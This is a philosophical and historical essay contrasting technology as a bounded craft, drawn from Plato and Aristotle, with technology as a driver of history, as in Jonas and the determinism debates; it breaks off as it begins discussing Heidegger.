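# Technology as a Bounded Craft and Technology as a Driver of History

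## The two conceptions and the words for them

Writers on technology have long used two different ideas of it. In one, technology is a collection of separate skills and tools, such as carpentry, medicine or navigation, and each serves a purpose that somebody outside the craft has chosen. In the other, a few great inventions (farming, printing, steam power) change how whole societies live, often over centuries and often in ways nobody intended. Greek philosophers gave the idea of separate crafts its classical form. The idea of world-changing inventions owes more to historians and social scientists of the last two hundred years. People now draw on both ideas when they argue about how to govern artificial intelligence.

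A shipwright, for example, knows which timber will bend without splitting, how to set frames on a keel and how much sail a hull can bear. The merchant who orders the vessel decides whether it will carry grain or soldiers. If the hull is sound and suits that use, the shipwright has done good work, and others are responsible for judging whether the voyage was a good idea.

In the four centuries after 1400, the same ocean-going ships allowed a few states on Europe's Atlantic coast to send guns, goods and settlers to other continents and keep them supplied there. One familiar account of European empire starts from that fact. Lisbon's shipwrights did not set out to produce an empire, and their standards for a good hull have no bearing on whether there should have been one.

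The shipwright's case rests on what this report calls the *craft view*, that technology is a set of separate skills and tools, and that people outside each craft set its purpose and judge its use. The story of empire rests on the *driver view*, that major technologies cause large and lasting changes in how societies live, produce and fight.

### Purpose, scale and control

The contrast between the craft view and the driver view combines three separate questions. The question of purpose is whether a technology has a fixed use or can serve ends that its makers never considered. A land mine has about as fixed a purpose as a made thing can have, and a computer has hardly any fixed purpose. The question of scale is how much of life the technology changes, for how many people, and for how long. The question of control is who, if anybody, can speed it up, slow it down, redirect it or stop it. That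 could be the owner, the trade, the state, several states acting together, or nobody.

None of the authors discussed below draws the division in quite this way. It is a new working tool, and it is useful only if the two conceptions lead to different answers.

In November 1847 the American senator Daniel Webster opened a new stretch of railroad in New Hampshire and told his audience that the era was altogether new and its future "known only to Omniscience". He was describing change on an enormous scale with no one visibly in control. Benjamin Franklin, Thomas Jefferson and the French republicans of their time had also thought highly of mechanical invention. But Leo Marx, a historian of American culture, points out in *Technology* (2010) that they valued it as a means to political ends, above all freedom from kings, aristocrats and churches. Franklin turned down a patent on his stove because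 he thought that inventors owed their inventions to the public. For these men, the purpose of invention came from politics, however large its effects.

In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that technology has very large effects and that corporate and military leaders, along with the professional bodies of physicians and engineers, direct them. In his view, these groups have more say over the growth of cities, the design of homes and the experience of work than all the institutions of government together. His complaint is about who has this control. The QWERTY keyboard is an example of the opposite combination, since the order of its keys matters little, yet no typist, manufacturer or government is in a good position to change it.

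If each question had only two possible answers, there would be eight positions. The craft view in its fullest form is one (fixed purpose, modest effects, firm control from outside), and the driver view in its most dramatic form is another (open purpose, vast effects, hardly any control). But under the bare definitions given above, a person can hold both views about the same ship, because the craft view concerns purpose and control while the driver view concerns scale. The disagreement starts when somebody infers one answer from another, for instance "nobody can steer it" from "this will change everything". Lack of control does not follow from scale alone, so it needs its own evidence, though it may well be true of some technologies. An industry on which millions of people depend is presumably harder to redirect than a workshop.

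### From *techne* to "technology"

For most of European history, no single word covered what the driver view calls technology. The Greek word *techne* first meant a carpenter's knowledge of how to make things from wood, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, and Greek speakers later extended it to piloting a ship, playing an instrument, farming, healing and governing a city. Richard Parry's *Episteme and Techne*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects the crafts that Plato's characters mention, including shipbuilding, piloting, weaving, cookery, generalship and geometry. Each craft is distinguished by its *ergon*, its function or characteristic result, as a garment is the result of weaving and health the result of medicine. The shipbuilder and the pilot therefore practise two separate crafts rather than two parts of one thing called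 shipping.

Latin writers translated *techne* as *ars*, from which English gets "art" in the old sense of a skill. Medieval scholars set the "mechanical arts" beside the liberal arts. Hugh of Saint Victor, who taught in Paris in the twelfth century, counted seven mechanical arts, including seaborne trade, farming, hunting and medicine. These arts had low standing. Marx traces the habit of ranking the useful arts below the fine arts back to antiquity, and says it went along with ranking the body below the soul and the work of slaves below the work of the free.

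"Technology" came into English in the seventeenth century, meaning the study of the mechanic arts, or a treatise on them, rather than any of these activities. It joined *techne* to the ending found in "geology". The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still had this sense in mind in 1861, when the word suggested higher technical education. In 1829 Jacob Bigelow, a physician who taught at Harvard, published lectures under the title *Elements of Technology*, and for over a century scholars mistakenly credited him with the modern meaning. Leo Marx (1997) did so in *Technology*, the first version of his essay. He withdrew the claim in the 2010 revision, noting that Bigelow had meant the field of study, made no significant use of the word in the lectures themselves, and reissued the book in 1840 as *The Useful Arts*. Arnold Toynbee lectured on the Industrial Revolution in 1880–81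 without using the word, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 has no entry for it.

The modern sense of "technology" came from German, as the historian Eric Schatzberg recounts in *Technik Comes to America* (2006). In the second half of the nineteenth century, German speakers began to use *die Technik* for the practical arts as a whole, especially those of engineers and modern industry. The American economist Thorstein Veblen met the idea in German social theory and expanded the English word "technology" to cover the industrial arts themselves, including the material means of production. Schatzberg considers Veblen's concept subtle and thinks that most of those who borrowed it missed the subtlety, including the historian Charles Beard, who in the late 1920s tied the word firmly to progress and gave it a deterministic reading. The new sense reached the general public only in the 1930s.

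The meaning of "technology" did not settle either. In a later book, Schatzberg distinguishes three modern senses of the word (industrial arts, applied science and technique) and finds that people still confuse them. "Technology raised output" might refer to looms, the chemistry of dyes or a better way of organising a shift, and a reader often cannot tell which.

Marx proposes that English speakers wanted a new word because two changes in the nineteenth century had left a "semantic void". The first was in attitude. Webster's generation had started to treat machines as progress itself rather than a means to it, but "mechanic arts" still brought to mind men with dirty hands at workbenches. The second change was in the machines themselves. An *artifact* is a single made object with a function, such as a steam locomotive. A *sociotechnical system*, such as a railroad, consists of artifacts together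 with the skills, organisations, rules and habits that make them work. Besides locomotives, a railroad needed track, bridges, stations and signals; a corporation with a great deal of capital; knowledge of railroad engineering and telegraphy; a trained workforce able to keep trains moving day and night in all weathers; and standard track gauges and time zones. The locomotive was an essential but small part of this, so "machine" was too narrow a name for the whole, and "technology" was vague enough to cover it.

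This is plausible but hard to test. Marx assumes the void existed, and much of the evidence for it is the later success of the word, which the void is supposed to explain. The senator's difficulty finding adjectives in his speech adds little. Schatzberg's account, by contrast, is based on a definite route from German texts to American ones. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since Marx explains why there was a demand for such a word and Schatzberg explains where this one came from.

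### The noun as an agent

Marx worries mainly about how the vagueness of the word "technology" affects people's thinking. He wrote in 1997 that the general concept is "almost completely vacuous", because hardly anything is true of both poison gas and surgical instruments, and so nobody can say anything useful about the moral worth of technology as such. He argued that technology is not an entity and corresponds to no particular kind of object, social group, profession or body of ideas. Yet people picture it as a thing, usually a car, a reactor or a telephone. Marx calls this *reification*, a term he takes from the philosopher Georg Lukács, who used it to mean treating a relation between people as though it were an object with a life of its own.

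Once the noun stands for a thing, speakers make it the subject of active verbs. Marx's example is a stock sentence from history books, in which the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. The sentence omits the landowners who bought the machines and dismissed the workers. (The history is also doubtful, since black southerners were moving north in large numbers during the First World War, a generation before mechanical pickers went on general sale.) Marx thinks that people who hear enough sentences like this come to feel that events are beyond anyone's control, and stop asking about the owners, managers and officials who make the decisions. In the 1997 essay he calls the results mystification, passivity and fatalism. The revision leaves out the word "vacuous" but makes the main point just as strongly: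 "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen."

Tympas reports in *Notes on the hazardousness of the concept 'technology'* that historians of technology who study the concept seem to agree that Marx's argument is important. Marx makes a good case that large technologies have no clear boundary. Automotive technology includes the engine and the assembly line, and perhaps also the dealers, the roads, the rubber and glass industries, and the oil wells. He compares estimating its "impact" on society to estimating the impact of the skeleton on the body. His claim that a habit of speech makes people fatalistic has weaker support. He offers phrases from newspapers and magazines, gathered in what he calls an unscientific survey, which show that people talk this way but not that the talk makes them passive. English speakers also say that drought drove farmers off the land, without supposing that the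 drought had a plan. Marx could fairly answer that a mechanical cotton picker, unlike a drought, has an owner.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who defends parts of the driver view, replies to the charge that "technology" is an empty word by arguing that it is useful because it groups things by function. A plough, a crop rotation and a railway timetable have no material in common, but each does a job for somebody, which is a good reason to have one word for them all. "Weapon" is a general word of the same sort, and few people would call it empty. Dafoe also needs the word for his own theory, which concerns how military and economic competition narrows the paths that societies can take.

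This seems right as an answer to the charge that the term is "vacuous", but it does not address the complaint about agency, because a noun can have a good meaning and still mislead when it is the subject of a verb. Function also raises the question of whom a thing functions for, since the mechanical cotton picker served the landowner better than the field hand. It is probably sensible to keep the noun but check, whenever it is the subject of an active verb, that one could name the people and steps involved. "Railways lowered the cost of freight" passes this check easily, but "Technology is changing the way we live", which Marx regarded as the model of such sentences, passes only if the speaker adds a good deal more.

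### Determinism and constructivism

Two schools of explanation carry on this dispute. *Technological determinism* covers claims that technology develops partly by its own logic and that it shapes society. Critics use the label far more often than defenders do, mostly to dismiss a claim, so it helps to ask how strong a version is meant. Hard determinists think people have little choice. They would say that once the cotton-picking machine worked, southern farms had to adopt it and the field hands had to go, whatever anybody preferred. Soft determinists would say that the machine pushed farms towards mechanising by making hand labour look expensive, but that landowners, lawmakers and workers still settled how fast the change came and who bore the losses.

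*Social constructivism* explains technologies by the choices, interests and interpretations of social groups. A constructivist would ask who wanted the same machine, who paid for its years of development, and who decided that it "worked". It left more leaf and trash in the cotton than careful hand-picking did, so a grower short of labour might consider it a success when a mill owner would not.

The definition of determinism combines a claim about control, that technology follows a logic of its own, with a claim about scale, that technology shapes society. A person can accept one without the other. Constructivists mostly dispute the first, by showing that a machine could have taken another form or never appeared. They can be right about the cotton picker and still accept that, once most growers in a county owned one, very little hand-picking work was left there.

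## What bounded a craft in Greek thought

Neither Plato nor Aristotle wrote a book about technology. They bring in shipwrights, doctors and flute makers mostly to settle some other question, such as how to live, who should rule or what nature is. No single passage sets out what limits a craft, but four limits recur. A craft has a definite product. It serves a higher art, whose practitioners say what they need from it. Its purpose limits how many tools it needs and how big they should be. And somebody can master it completely without learning whether its results are good for anyone. (Scholars cite these works by book and chapter, or by the page numbers of a standard edition, so *Gorgias* 511 is the same passage in every translation.)

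### The product

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics* VI.4, defines *techne* as a disposition to make things that involves true reasoning. By a disposition he means a settled ability, which a builder still has when he is asleep. The maker reasons backwards from the product. In an example from Aristotle's *Metaphysics* VII, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a physician starts from what health is and asks what bodily state would bring it about. If the answer is an even balance in the body, he asks what would produce that, perhaps heat, and continues until he reaches something he can do at once, such as rubbing the patient. Aristotle remarks in *Ethics* III.3 that doctors do not deliberate about whether to heal, just as orators do not deliberate about whether to persuade.

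The product must also be something that might never have existed and that depends on a maker. This rules out the truths of geometry, which could not be otherwise, and oak trees, which grow by themselves. In *Physics* II.1, Aristotle borrows an example from the earlier thinker Antiphon. If someone buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Wood grows by itself, but a carpenter has to shape it into a bed.

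Aristotle separates craft from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to judge well how to act and live. Building aims at a house, which is separate from the activity of building it, whereas acting justly has no aim beyond acting well. A buyer can inspect a house without knowing anything about the builder's character, but according to *Ethics* II.4 a person acts justly in the full sense only if he knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake and has a firm character behind the choice. A builder who sets a wall crooked on purpose, to show an apprentice what to look for, is a better builder than one who cannot help it, but someone who wrongs a neighbour on purpose is worse than someone who does so by accident. In *Ethics* VI.5 Aristotle takes this difference as a reason to deny that practical wisdom is a craft.

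The idea of a separate product fits some crafts badly. When a flute player stops, no product remains. In Plato's *Charmides*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Critias objects that calculation yields nothing comparable to a house or a garment, and Socrates can reply only that it is still *about* something, odd and even numbers. Medicine does aim at a product, but a good doctor may fail to deliver it. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, dealt with this by separating the doctor's task, which is to try everything possible, from the doctor's goal, which is a cure. A carpenter with sound timber and tools who does the task properly also achieves the goal, so a failed house means that the carpenter made a mistake. A patient's death is much weaker evidence that the doctor did. An outsider judging a skill like medicine therefore has to examine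 how the work was done as well as its result, which takes some knowledge of the skill.

### Who gives the orders

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* begins by ranking crafts. In F. H. Peters's translation (Standard Ebooks), bridle-making comes under horsemanship, which comes under the art of war, along with everything else soldiers do. People make bridles in order to ride, and in this case ride in order to win, so they want victory more than bridles. Someone must still decide which wars to fight, and in the next chapter Aristotle gives the top place to politics, which settles what crafts a city should have, who should learn them and how far they should take them.

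In a ranking like this, two people know different things about the same object and need each other, but only one gives instructions. Aristotle says in *Physics* II.2 that the helmsman knows what form a helm should have and prescribes it, while the maker knows which wood to use and how to work it.

In *Republic* X, 601–602, Plato ranks the maker's understanding of an implement below the user's. He does so while criticizing poets and painters, who can depict a bridle convincingly without knowing what makes one good. Socrates distinguishes using a thing, making it and imitating it, and argues that the excellence of any implement depends entirely on its use. The flute player therefore tells the flute maker which flutes respond well, and the maker obeys. Socrates says that only the player knows which flutes are good, and that the maker has correct belief only because he has to listen to the player.

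The claim is plausible for flutes but doubtful as a general rule. Paul Shorey, who translated this passage, contrasted it with the poet Coleridge's remark that a groom knows more about horses than his master does. And the maker of the first flute had no flute players to consult. Medicine, the craft Socrates mentions most, is another exception, because its user is the patient, who mostly cannot prescribe the form of the cure. In Plato's *Laws*, a good doctor explains the illness to free patients and wins their cooperation before treating them, so the practitioner instructs the user, although the patient can still refuse.

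In *Politics* III.11, Aristotle considers the objection that only experts should judge experts. He replies that in some crafts the maker is not the best judge. A householder judges a house better than its builder, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. He uses this to support letting ordinary citizens elect officials and call them to account. Plato also put the judge of a craft outside it, as when a flute player judges the flute maker's work, but he did not conclude that ordinary citizens should judge their officials, and wanted philosophers to rule the city.

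### How many tools are enough

Aristotle says in *Politics* VII.4 that a ship the length of a hand would not be a ship, and neither would one a quarter of a mile long. The same thought is behind his remark in *Politics* I.8, in the version that Classical Wisdom reprints, that the tools of any art are "never unlimited, either in number or size". He is disagreeing there with the poet Solon, who had written that human riches have no limit. Aristotle thinks of true riches as a stock of tools for running a household or a city, and a household can use only a limited number of them.

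A craft is limited in its means, not in its end. Aristotle grants in *Politics* I.9 (translated by William Ellis as *A Treatise on Government*) that medicine pursues health without limit. But because health is the aim, the doctor stops treatment when another dose would do no good.

Trade for the sake of money has no such stopping point. The trader starts with money and ends with money, so the tool and the product are the same kind of thing, and he has no outside measure of when he has enough. Aristotle compares him to Midas, who starved because everything he touched turned to gold. He also observes that any possession has two uses. A shoe can be worn or exchanged, and exchange is a real use of the shoe, although nobody invented shoes for it. Once people value things for exchange, they can use other crafts to make money as well. In *Politics* I.9, Aristotle complains that they do this with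 generalship, which should bring victory, and with medicine, which should bring health.

Aristotle's explanation is that some people care about living but not about living well, and since their desires have no limit, they want means without limit. This makes the restraint on tools less secure than it looked in the case of the ship. It holds as long as the people who use a craft want something they can have enough of, but a doctor who wants money will find reasons to prescribe another dose. *Aristotle on Moneymaking* (Thakkar, 2025) argues that Aristotle should have applied this criticism to the rest of his political theory, and that in several places he failed to because he thought of a political community as an arrangement of offices. If this is right, Aristotle identified one way a craft can stop serving its purpose but largely left it out of his account of how to organise a city.

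### The pilot on the quay

In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), an ambitious Athenian named Callicles recommends studying rhetoric because it can save a man's life in court. Socrates answers that swimming saves lives too, and nobody thinks it grand. A ship's pilot brings people home from Egypt or the Black Sea with their children and goods, charges two drachmas at most, and then walks beside his ship without any airs. Socrates suggests that the pilot is modest because he does not know which passengers he helped by keeping them from drowning and which he harmed. He knows only that they are no better, in body or soul, than when they came aboard.

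Socrates has the pilot reason that a passenger with a terrible and incurable disease is unlucky to have survived, and that one whose soul is incurably corrupt is worse off still, since a wicked person cannot live well. Few modern readers will accept all of that, but a narrower point does not depend on it. Suppose one passenger is a midwife and another is on his way to poison his brother. The pilot needs the same knowledge of winds, stars and harbours to land them both, and he cannot use it to tell which is which. He may find out by talking to them on deck, as a neighbour might, but his seamanship does not help him do so.

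Larger effects make no difference either. Plato's Socrates next discusses the military engineer, who sometimes saves whole cities and could, if he liked, make speeches urging everyone to take up engineering. Callicles still looks down on engineers and would not let his son marry an engineer's daughter. Socrates thinks this is inconsistent, since Callicles praises rhetoric for keeping people alive. He asks Callicles to consider whether "the noble and the good are not something different from saving and being saved".

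In the *Charmides* (174), Socrates makes the same point more generally. Without the knowledge of good and evil, he says, medicine will still produce health, shoemaking produce shoes, and the pilot prevent deaths at sea, but nobody can count on any of it doing good.

Other passages seem to say the opposite. Earlier in the *Gorgias*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Socrates distinguishes a true craft from a mere knack partly on the ground that a craft seeks the welfare of its object. Medicine qualifies because it seeks the good of the body, while cookery fails because it aims at pleasure. The two claims are compatible if what is good for the body can differ from what is good for the person. In the *Laches* (195), the general Nicias says that doctors can tell health from sickness but cannot tell whether a particular man would be better off recovering. Medicine is still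 less neutral than piloting, since a doctor who worked to make bodies worse would be abandoning the purpose of medicine as Plato describes it.

Such a doctor would still be skilled. In *Republic* I, Socrates gets his companion to agree that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at secretly causing it. The oath attributed to Hippocrates has the physician promise to give nobody a deadly drug. There would be little reason for this promise if medical knowledge already kept him from poisoning people.

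Plato's fullest example of someone judging an invention is in the *Phaedrus* (274–275, in Harold Fowler's translation in the Perseus online library). The Egyptian god Theuth brings his inventions, including arithmetic, geometry, dice and writing, to King Thamus, who asks what each one is for, then praises or blames it. Theuth promises that writing will improve people's memories and make them wiser. Thamus replies that one person can invent an art, but someone else must judge how much it will help or harm its users, and that Theuth is too fond of his own invention to see what it will do. He predicts that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, read a great deal without a teacher, and mistakenly think they are wise.

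Unlike the flute player, Thamus judges a device he has never used. He grants that writing works for reminding people of things. His objection is about scale, because he is predicting what writing will do to the minds of a whole population once it is common. Plato treats this as a fair question, and one the inventor is badly placed to answer. The story gives no evidence that a king is well placed to answer it either, except that Socrates agrees with this one. Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian tales to suit himself, and Plato put the whole exchange in writing. Thamus does not forbid anything, at least in the part of the story that Socrates repeats.

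### Crafts as the basis of human life

In Plato's *Protagoras* (320–322), the visiting teacher Protagoras tells a myth in which human beings need the crafts to survive. When the gods created animals, Epimetheus handed out fur, claws, speed and wings until none were left, and human beings were naked. His brother Prometheus then stole fire and technical skill from Hephaestus and Athena. With these, people made houses, clothes, shoes and bedding and learned to get food from the earth.

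Even with the crafts, people lived scattered, and wild animals killed them. They gathered into cities for safety, but they wronged one another there, so they scattered and began to die again. Zeus finally sent Hermes to bring them a sense of shame and justice. Hermes asked whether he should distribute these like the crafts, where one doctor serves many people who know no medicine. Zeus told him to give them to everybody, because no city could last if only a few had them.

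Protagoras's myth gives crafts a larger role but still treats them as bounded. They create an entire way of life, and humans would have died out without them. Yet crafts such as carpentry cannot supply the justice that cities lack, and a society cannot leave justice to specialists. Although they agree on little else, Protagoras and the Socrates of the *Gorgias* agree on this limit to the crafts.

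Sophocles' *Antigone*, first performed around 441 BC, includes a famous chorus about human skill (lines 332–375). The elders of Thebes sing that many things are *deinos*, which can mean wonderful, terrible or clever, but that nothing is more so than a human being. Humans cross the winter sea, plough the soil year after year, trap birds and fish, yoke horses and bulls, teach themselves speech, build shelter and find cures for hard diseases. Death is the only thing they cannot overcome. The philosopher Hans Jonas later used this chorus to illustrate technology before the modern age.

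The chorus does not fit well with the idea of many separate crafts, because the elders sing of one clever creature that sails, ploughs and heals, rather than of different people with different products. They say that ploughing wears away the Earth but also call her tireless and imperishable, so it is hard to tell whether they think it harms her. But they end much as Protagoras does, saying that with the same skill, which is beyond anything one could expect, a human being comes sometimes to evil and sometimes to good. Those who respect the laws of the land and the justice of the gods stand high in their city, while the reckless have no city.

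### Shuttles that weave by themselves

In *Politics* I.4 Aristotle imagines tools that could do their own work, on command or by anticipating what was wanted. He compares them to the moving statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus and the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which in Homer roll into the gods' assembly unaided. He says that if "shuttles wove and quills played harps of themselves", master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves (trans. H. Rackham, quoted in *Robots and Unemployment*, 2015).

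*Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, an article on ancient automata, contrasts two readings of Aristotle's remark that self-moving tools would end the need for slaves. He may have meant that slavery would end only if the impossible happened, or that such tools were possible but nobody had them yet. The article defends a version of the second reading. Homer describes wheels under Hephaestus's tripods and rivets in them, which suggests that the god built them and did not merely enchant them. Daedalus was a man, not a god, and a comic writer of the period attributed the movement of one of his statues to the quicksilver inside it. Aristotle himself compared a developing embryo to a mechanical puppet theatre that keeps going after someone sets it in motion.

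Sylvia Berryman, however, who has written on mechanical explanation in antiquity, regards the marvels in Homer as divine magic, and Palaiphatos, a contemporary of Aristotle, called a walking statue impossible. Aristotle's Greek conditional implies that tools do not in fact work by themselves, but it leaves open whether they ever could. The article makes a good case that educated Athenians could picture such devices as machines, but its case that Aristotle considered them a serious possibility is weaker.

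On either reading, Aristotle ties a social institution to the state of tools, much as the driver view does, but the connection is looser than it first appears. Right after this passage he says that a shuttle is a tool for making things, whereas a slave helps the master to live, which applies his distinction between making and acting to property. In the next chapter he gives a bad argument that some people are slaves by nature. Weaving machines would remove much of the need for slaves, but they would not affect that argument.

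Some modern historians, including Marc Bloch, Moses Finley and Jean-Pierre Vernant, have suggested that ancient societies had little reason to develop labour-saving devices because slave labour was available. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* partly agrees, but also reports that Serafina Cuomo doubts whether it makes sense to look for technological progress in antiquity at all, since craftsmen worked in many places and hardly any wrote down their discoveries.

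### A craft of ruling

If every craft takes its purpose from a higher one, someone has to be at the top, and Plato hoped that this person would have a craft too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ruling in the *Republic* is a *techne* that looks after the welfare of the city, as medicine looks after the body. Carpenters and farmers each know about some part of the city's good, while rulers deliberate about the whole. The *Statesman* compares the ruler to an architect, who gives orders but doesn't build, and then to a weaver, because the ruler combines the laws and the other kinds of expertise into a whole. A general who knows how to wage a war still depends on the statesman to know whether to wage it.

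Such a craft would break the pattern, since its practitioners would have to know what the pilot does not. Plato saw this difficulty in the *Euthydemus* (288–292), where Socrates looks for a kind of knowledge that covers both making something and using it. Generalship does not qualify, because generals who capture a city hand it over to the politicians, as hunters hand over quails. That leaves the art of kings. Kings cannot merely make people rich or free, since those things are good only for people who know how to use them, so they must make people wise and good. Those people would presumably be good at making others good, and Socrates admits that he and his companions are no nearer an answer than when they began.

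Aristotle avoided the problem of finding a product for ruling by no longer treating it as a craft. He puts politics at the top, as Plato does, but in *Ethics* VI.8 he says that political understanding and practical wisdom are the same disposition. Ruling then needs no separate product, because its aim is to live and act well. But this also means that nobody can inspect a ruler's wisdom as one inspects a house, or learn it from a manual. The Stoics still called virtue a *techne* but changed what the word meant. In Cicero's *On Ends*, the Stoic speaker Cato says that wisdom is more like acting and dancing, where the performance itself is the end, than like medicine or navigation.

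### What the bounds leave open

All four bounds concern what a craftsman knows and what his work is for. They do not limit how large a craft's effects can be. The engineer saves cities, writing may change how a nation remembers, and in the myth of Prometheus the crafts keep the human race alive. The bounds do not limit the size of a workshop either. Moradi writes in *Technology & Transformation* that *techne* centred on individual work and that an ancient craftsman would have found mass production inconceivable. That is true of production by machines, but the orator Demosthenes says in his first speech against his guardian that his father owned more than thirty slaves who made knives and another twenty who made couches, and lists them as sources of income.

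The bounds also describe how a craft ought to relate to the rest of life, which is not always how it did. They rely on somebody outside the craft who knows what it is for and has the authority to say so, and Aristotle's money-making doctor already evades that authority. When writers such as Xenophon and Aristotle say that a craftsman cannot judge the worth of his work, they are partly reporting something about knowledge and partly repeating the opinion of their class. Xenophon thought that the workshop trades narrowed a man's interests to his own welfare, while farming and war left a gentleman free to attend to his friends and city. Aristotle would not have made craftsmen citizens of the best state. The case of the pilot seems free of this class bias, since it would apply equally to a pilot of noble birth.

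Aristotle, too, recognised that crafts change. In *Politics* II.8 he accepts that medicine and physical training had improved by departing from tradition. But he warns against treating laws the same way, because people obey laws out of habit and frequent changes weaken the habit. In VII.11 he advises cities to build walls because missiles and siege engines have become so accurate. Some of his contemporaries thought walls unworthy of brave men, a view he calls old-fashioned. He adds that cities should use every known defence and invent new ones, because attackers are always looking for an advantage.

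## The argument that modern technology broke the bounds

Plato and Aristotle may have seen no need to limit how far the effects of a craft could spread, since a ship did not change the sea it crossed. Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger and later taught in New York, thought that the effects of modern technology were no longer naturally limited in this way, so ethics would have to change. He presented this argument to a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles in September 1972, and a journal published it the following spring.

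### Jonas's premises

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, begins with the *Antigone* chorus, which he reads as a picture of people whose skill leaves land and sea undiminished. They build a city, and questions of right and wrong arise only in their dealings with one another inside it. He concludes that ancient *techne*, apart from medicine, was ethically neutral. It did nature no permanent harm, so people had no such harm to answer for. They also regarded it as a limited response to necessity rather than their real calling, and no craft could remake human beings.

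Traditional morality suited such a world. "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's rule against using people merely as means both concern people who are alive at the same time as the agent. Nobody blamed a well-meaning man for what his careful act led to a century later. Jonas thinks this was reasonable, because people with so little power over the distant future had no duty to foresee it.

The effects of modern technology reach further, across the globe and into the distant future, and many of them are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each addition changes the conditions for whoever acts next. People therefore keep meeting unprecedented situations where experience is little help. Jonas gives few worked examples, but a good one came to light two years later. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons since about 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and they passed any test that a refrigeration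 engineer would have applied. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

Success also creates a demand for more. People need technical ability to run an artificial environment, and each success brings that ability more prestige and money, leaving less for other human abilities. Jonas thinks this is how invention, once a means to modest ends, became what many people regard as the purpose of the human race. He offers this as an observation about his age and cites no evidence. The loop is plausible for an industry or a research laboratory, but it is less clear how one would check it for humanity as a whole.

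His last premise is that people know more about how to make things than about what those things will do. They therefore have a duty to learn as much as they can about the effects, and to treat what they still do not know as a reason for restraint.

The refrigerator shows why Jonas turns to government. A household that buys one cannot learn what the gas does, and its own share of the damage is negligible. Only the total matters, so the responsibility has to lie with somebody who can act on the total. Jonas concludes that morality must enter the realm of making, from which it had stayed away, as public policy. His new imperative is to act only in ways that allow genuine human life to continue, and he addresses it to public policy more than to private conduct. Governments did roughly this with chlorofluorocarbons, which a 1987 treaty began to phase out.

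The step from cumulative effects to collective rules is convincing, and it does not depend on the claim about humanity's purpose. Jonas himself points out some of the argument's weaker places. Representative governments answer to living voters, and no one lobbies for the unborn. He also sees no contradiction in wanting happiness now even if it means humanity's end, so Kant's test of consistency cannot forbid it. He thinks the duty to keep humanity going needs a metaphysical basis, and admits near the end of the essay that he is stuck. By 1979 this troubled him less, and he wrote that people agree by instinct on averting catastrophe, without waiting for philosophers to prove that they should. For him the practical lesson was never to let humanity get into a lifeboat situation, where survival would override every other rule.

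Technology now also works on human beings themselves. Jonas discusses slower ageing, genetic control, and the use of drugs or electrodes to change behaviour. A doctor who gives a drug to relieve a patient's distress is doing what medicine has always done, but the same drug and skill can easily be used to relieve a school or an employer of somebody's difficult behaviour. Aristotle complained of doctors who practised for money, but they were departing from a settled idea of health, which modern medicine lacks.

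### A process instead of a stock of tools

The argument so far does not explain why people keep inventing once they have what they need. Jonas took up that question in *Towards a Philosophy of Technology* (1979) and in a parallel German essay two years later. Lopes (2025), in *A Filosofia da Tecnologia em Hans Jonas*, sums up Jonas's answer by saying that earlier technology was a possession and a state, while modern technology is an enterprise and a process.

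A people used to have a stock of tools and skills that matched a fairly constant set of wants. Šimek, in *Etika techniky podle Hanse Jonase*, which follows the German version, reports Jonas's view that the great classical cultures soon reached technical saturation and then kept using what they had. The move from hunting to farming took a very long time, and faster changes came mostly by accident. Nobody had a method for producing improvements or claimed that they ought to continue forever. In modern technology, by contrast, a new device often leads people to think of a new end, which becomes a necessity, and they then need better devices to meet it.

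Jonas, in *Seventeenth Century and After*, dates this change to the later nineteenth century. The first steam-powered mills made the same cloth people had always wanted, and craftsmen designed much of the machinery with little help from science. The chemical and electrical industries, by contrast, came out of the laboratory and offered people things they had never wished for. He calls such technologies "goal-setting rather than merely goal-serving". He says computers and radar sets would have stood idle a century earlier, yet his own world could not do without them.

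If this is right, it undermines Aristotle's limit on tools more than any amount of damage to nature would. The doctor in Aristotle's example knew to stop when the patient was healthy, but nobody had a prior idea of how much computing was enough.

Šimek lists the pressures that Jonas saw behind the process, including population growth, economic competition, the desire for profit and power, and the dependence of large centralised states on communications. Jonas thought that all of these rested on the belief that there is always something new and better to find, and he considered that belief probably true. He also supposed at the time that socialist states had a somewhat better chance of stabilising technology, but in a 1990 interview he said that communism had done worse than the West.

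Jonas's argument is in tension with his call for public policy. His essay on the seventeenth century ends with the claim that technology is "stronger than politics" and has become destiny. Taken literally, that would make laws useless. Lopes similarly asks how ethics could restrain a process with so much necessity of its own. Jonas later answered by appealing to fear. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he advised people to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones because, in a sentence that the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He evidently believed that frightened people could still change technology's course, so "destiny" is probably best read as a warning. But his advice fits awkwardly with his premise that forecasts are poor. People would then have many possible disasters to choose from,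 including some that would come from *not* developing something, such as a vaccine.

### Heidegger, Ellul and Arendt

Jonas worries mainly about what technology does, while his teacher, Heidegger, was concerned with how the world looks to people who live by it. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger compares an old windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores no energy, with a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant's operators see the river as a supply of water pressure, and the holiday industry keeps even the scenic Rhine on call for tour groups. Heidegger calls things that people encounter in this way *standing-reserve*. Daniel (2022), in *Technology, Heidegger, Craft*, explains that nobody chooses this view from among several interpretations, because the world simply appears to people as stock to order up.

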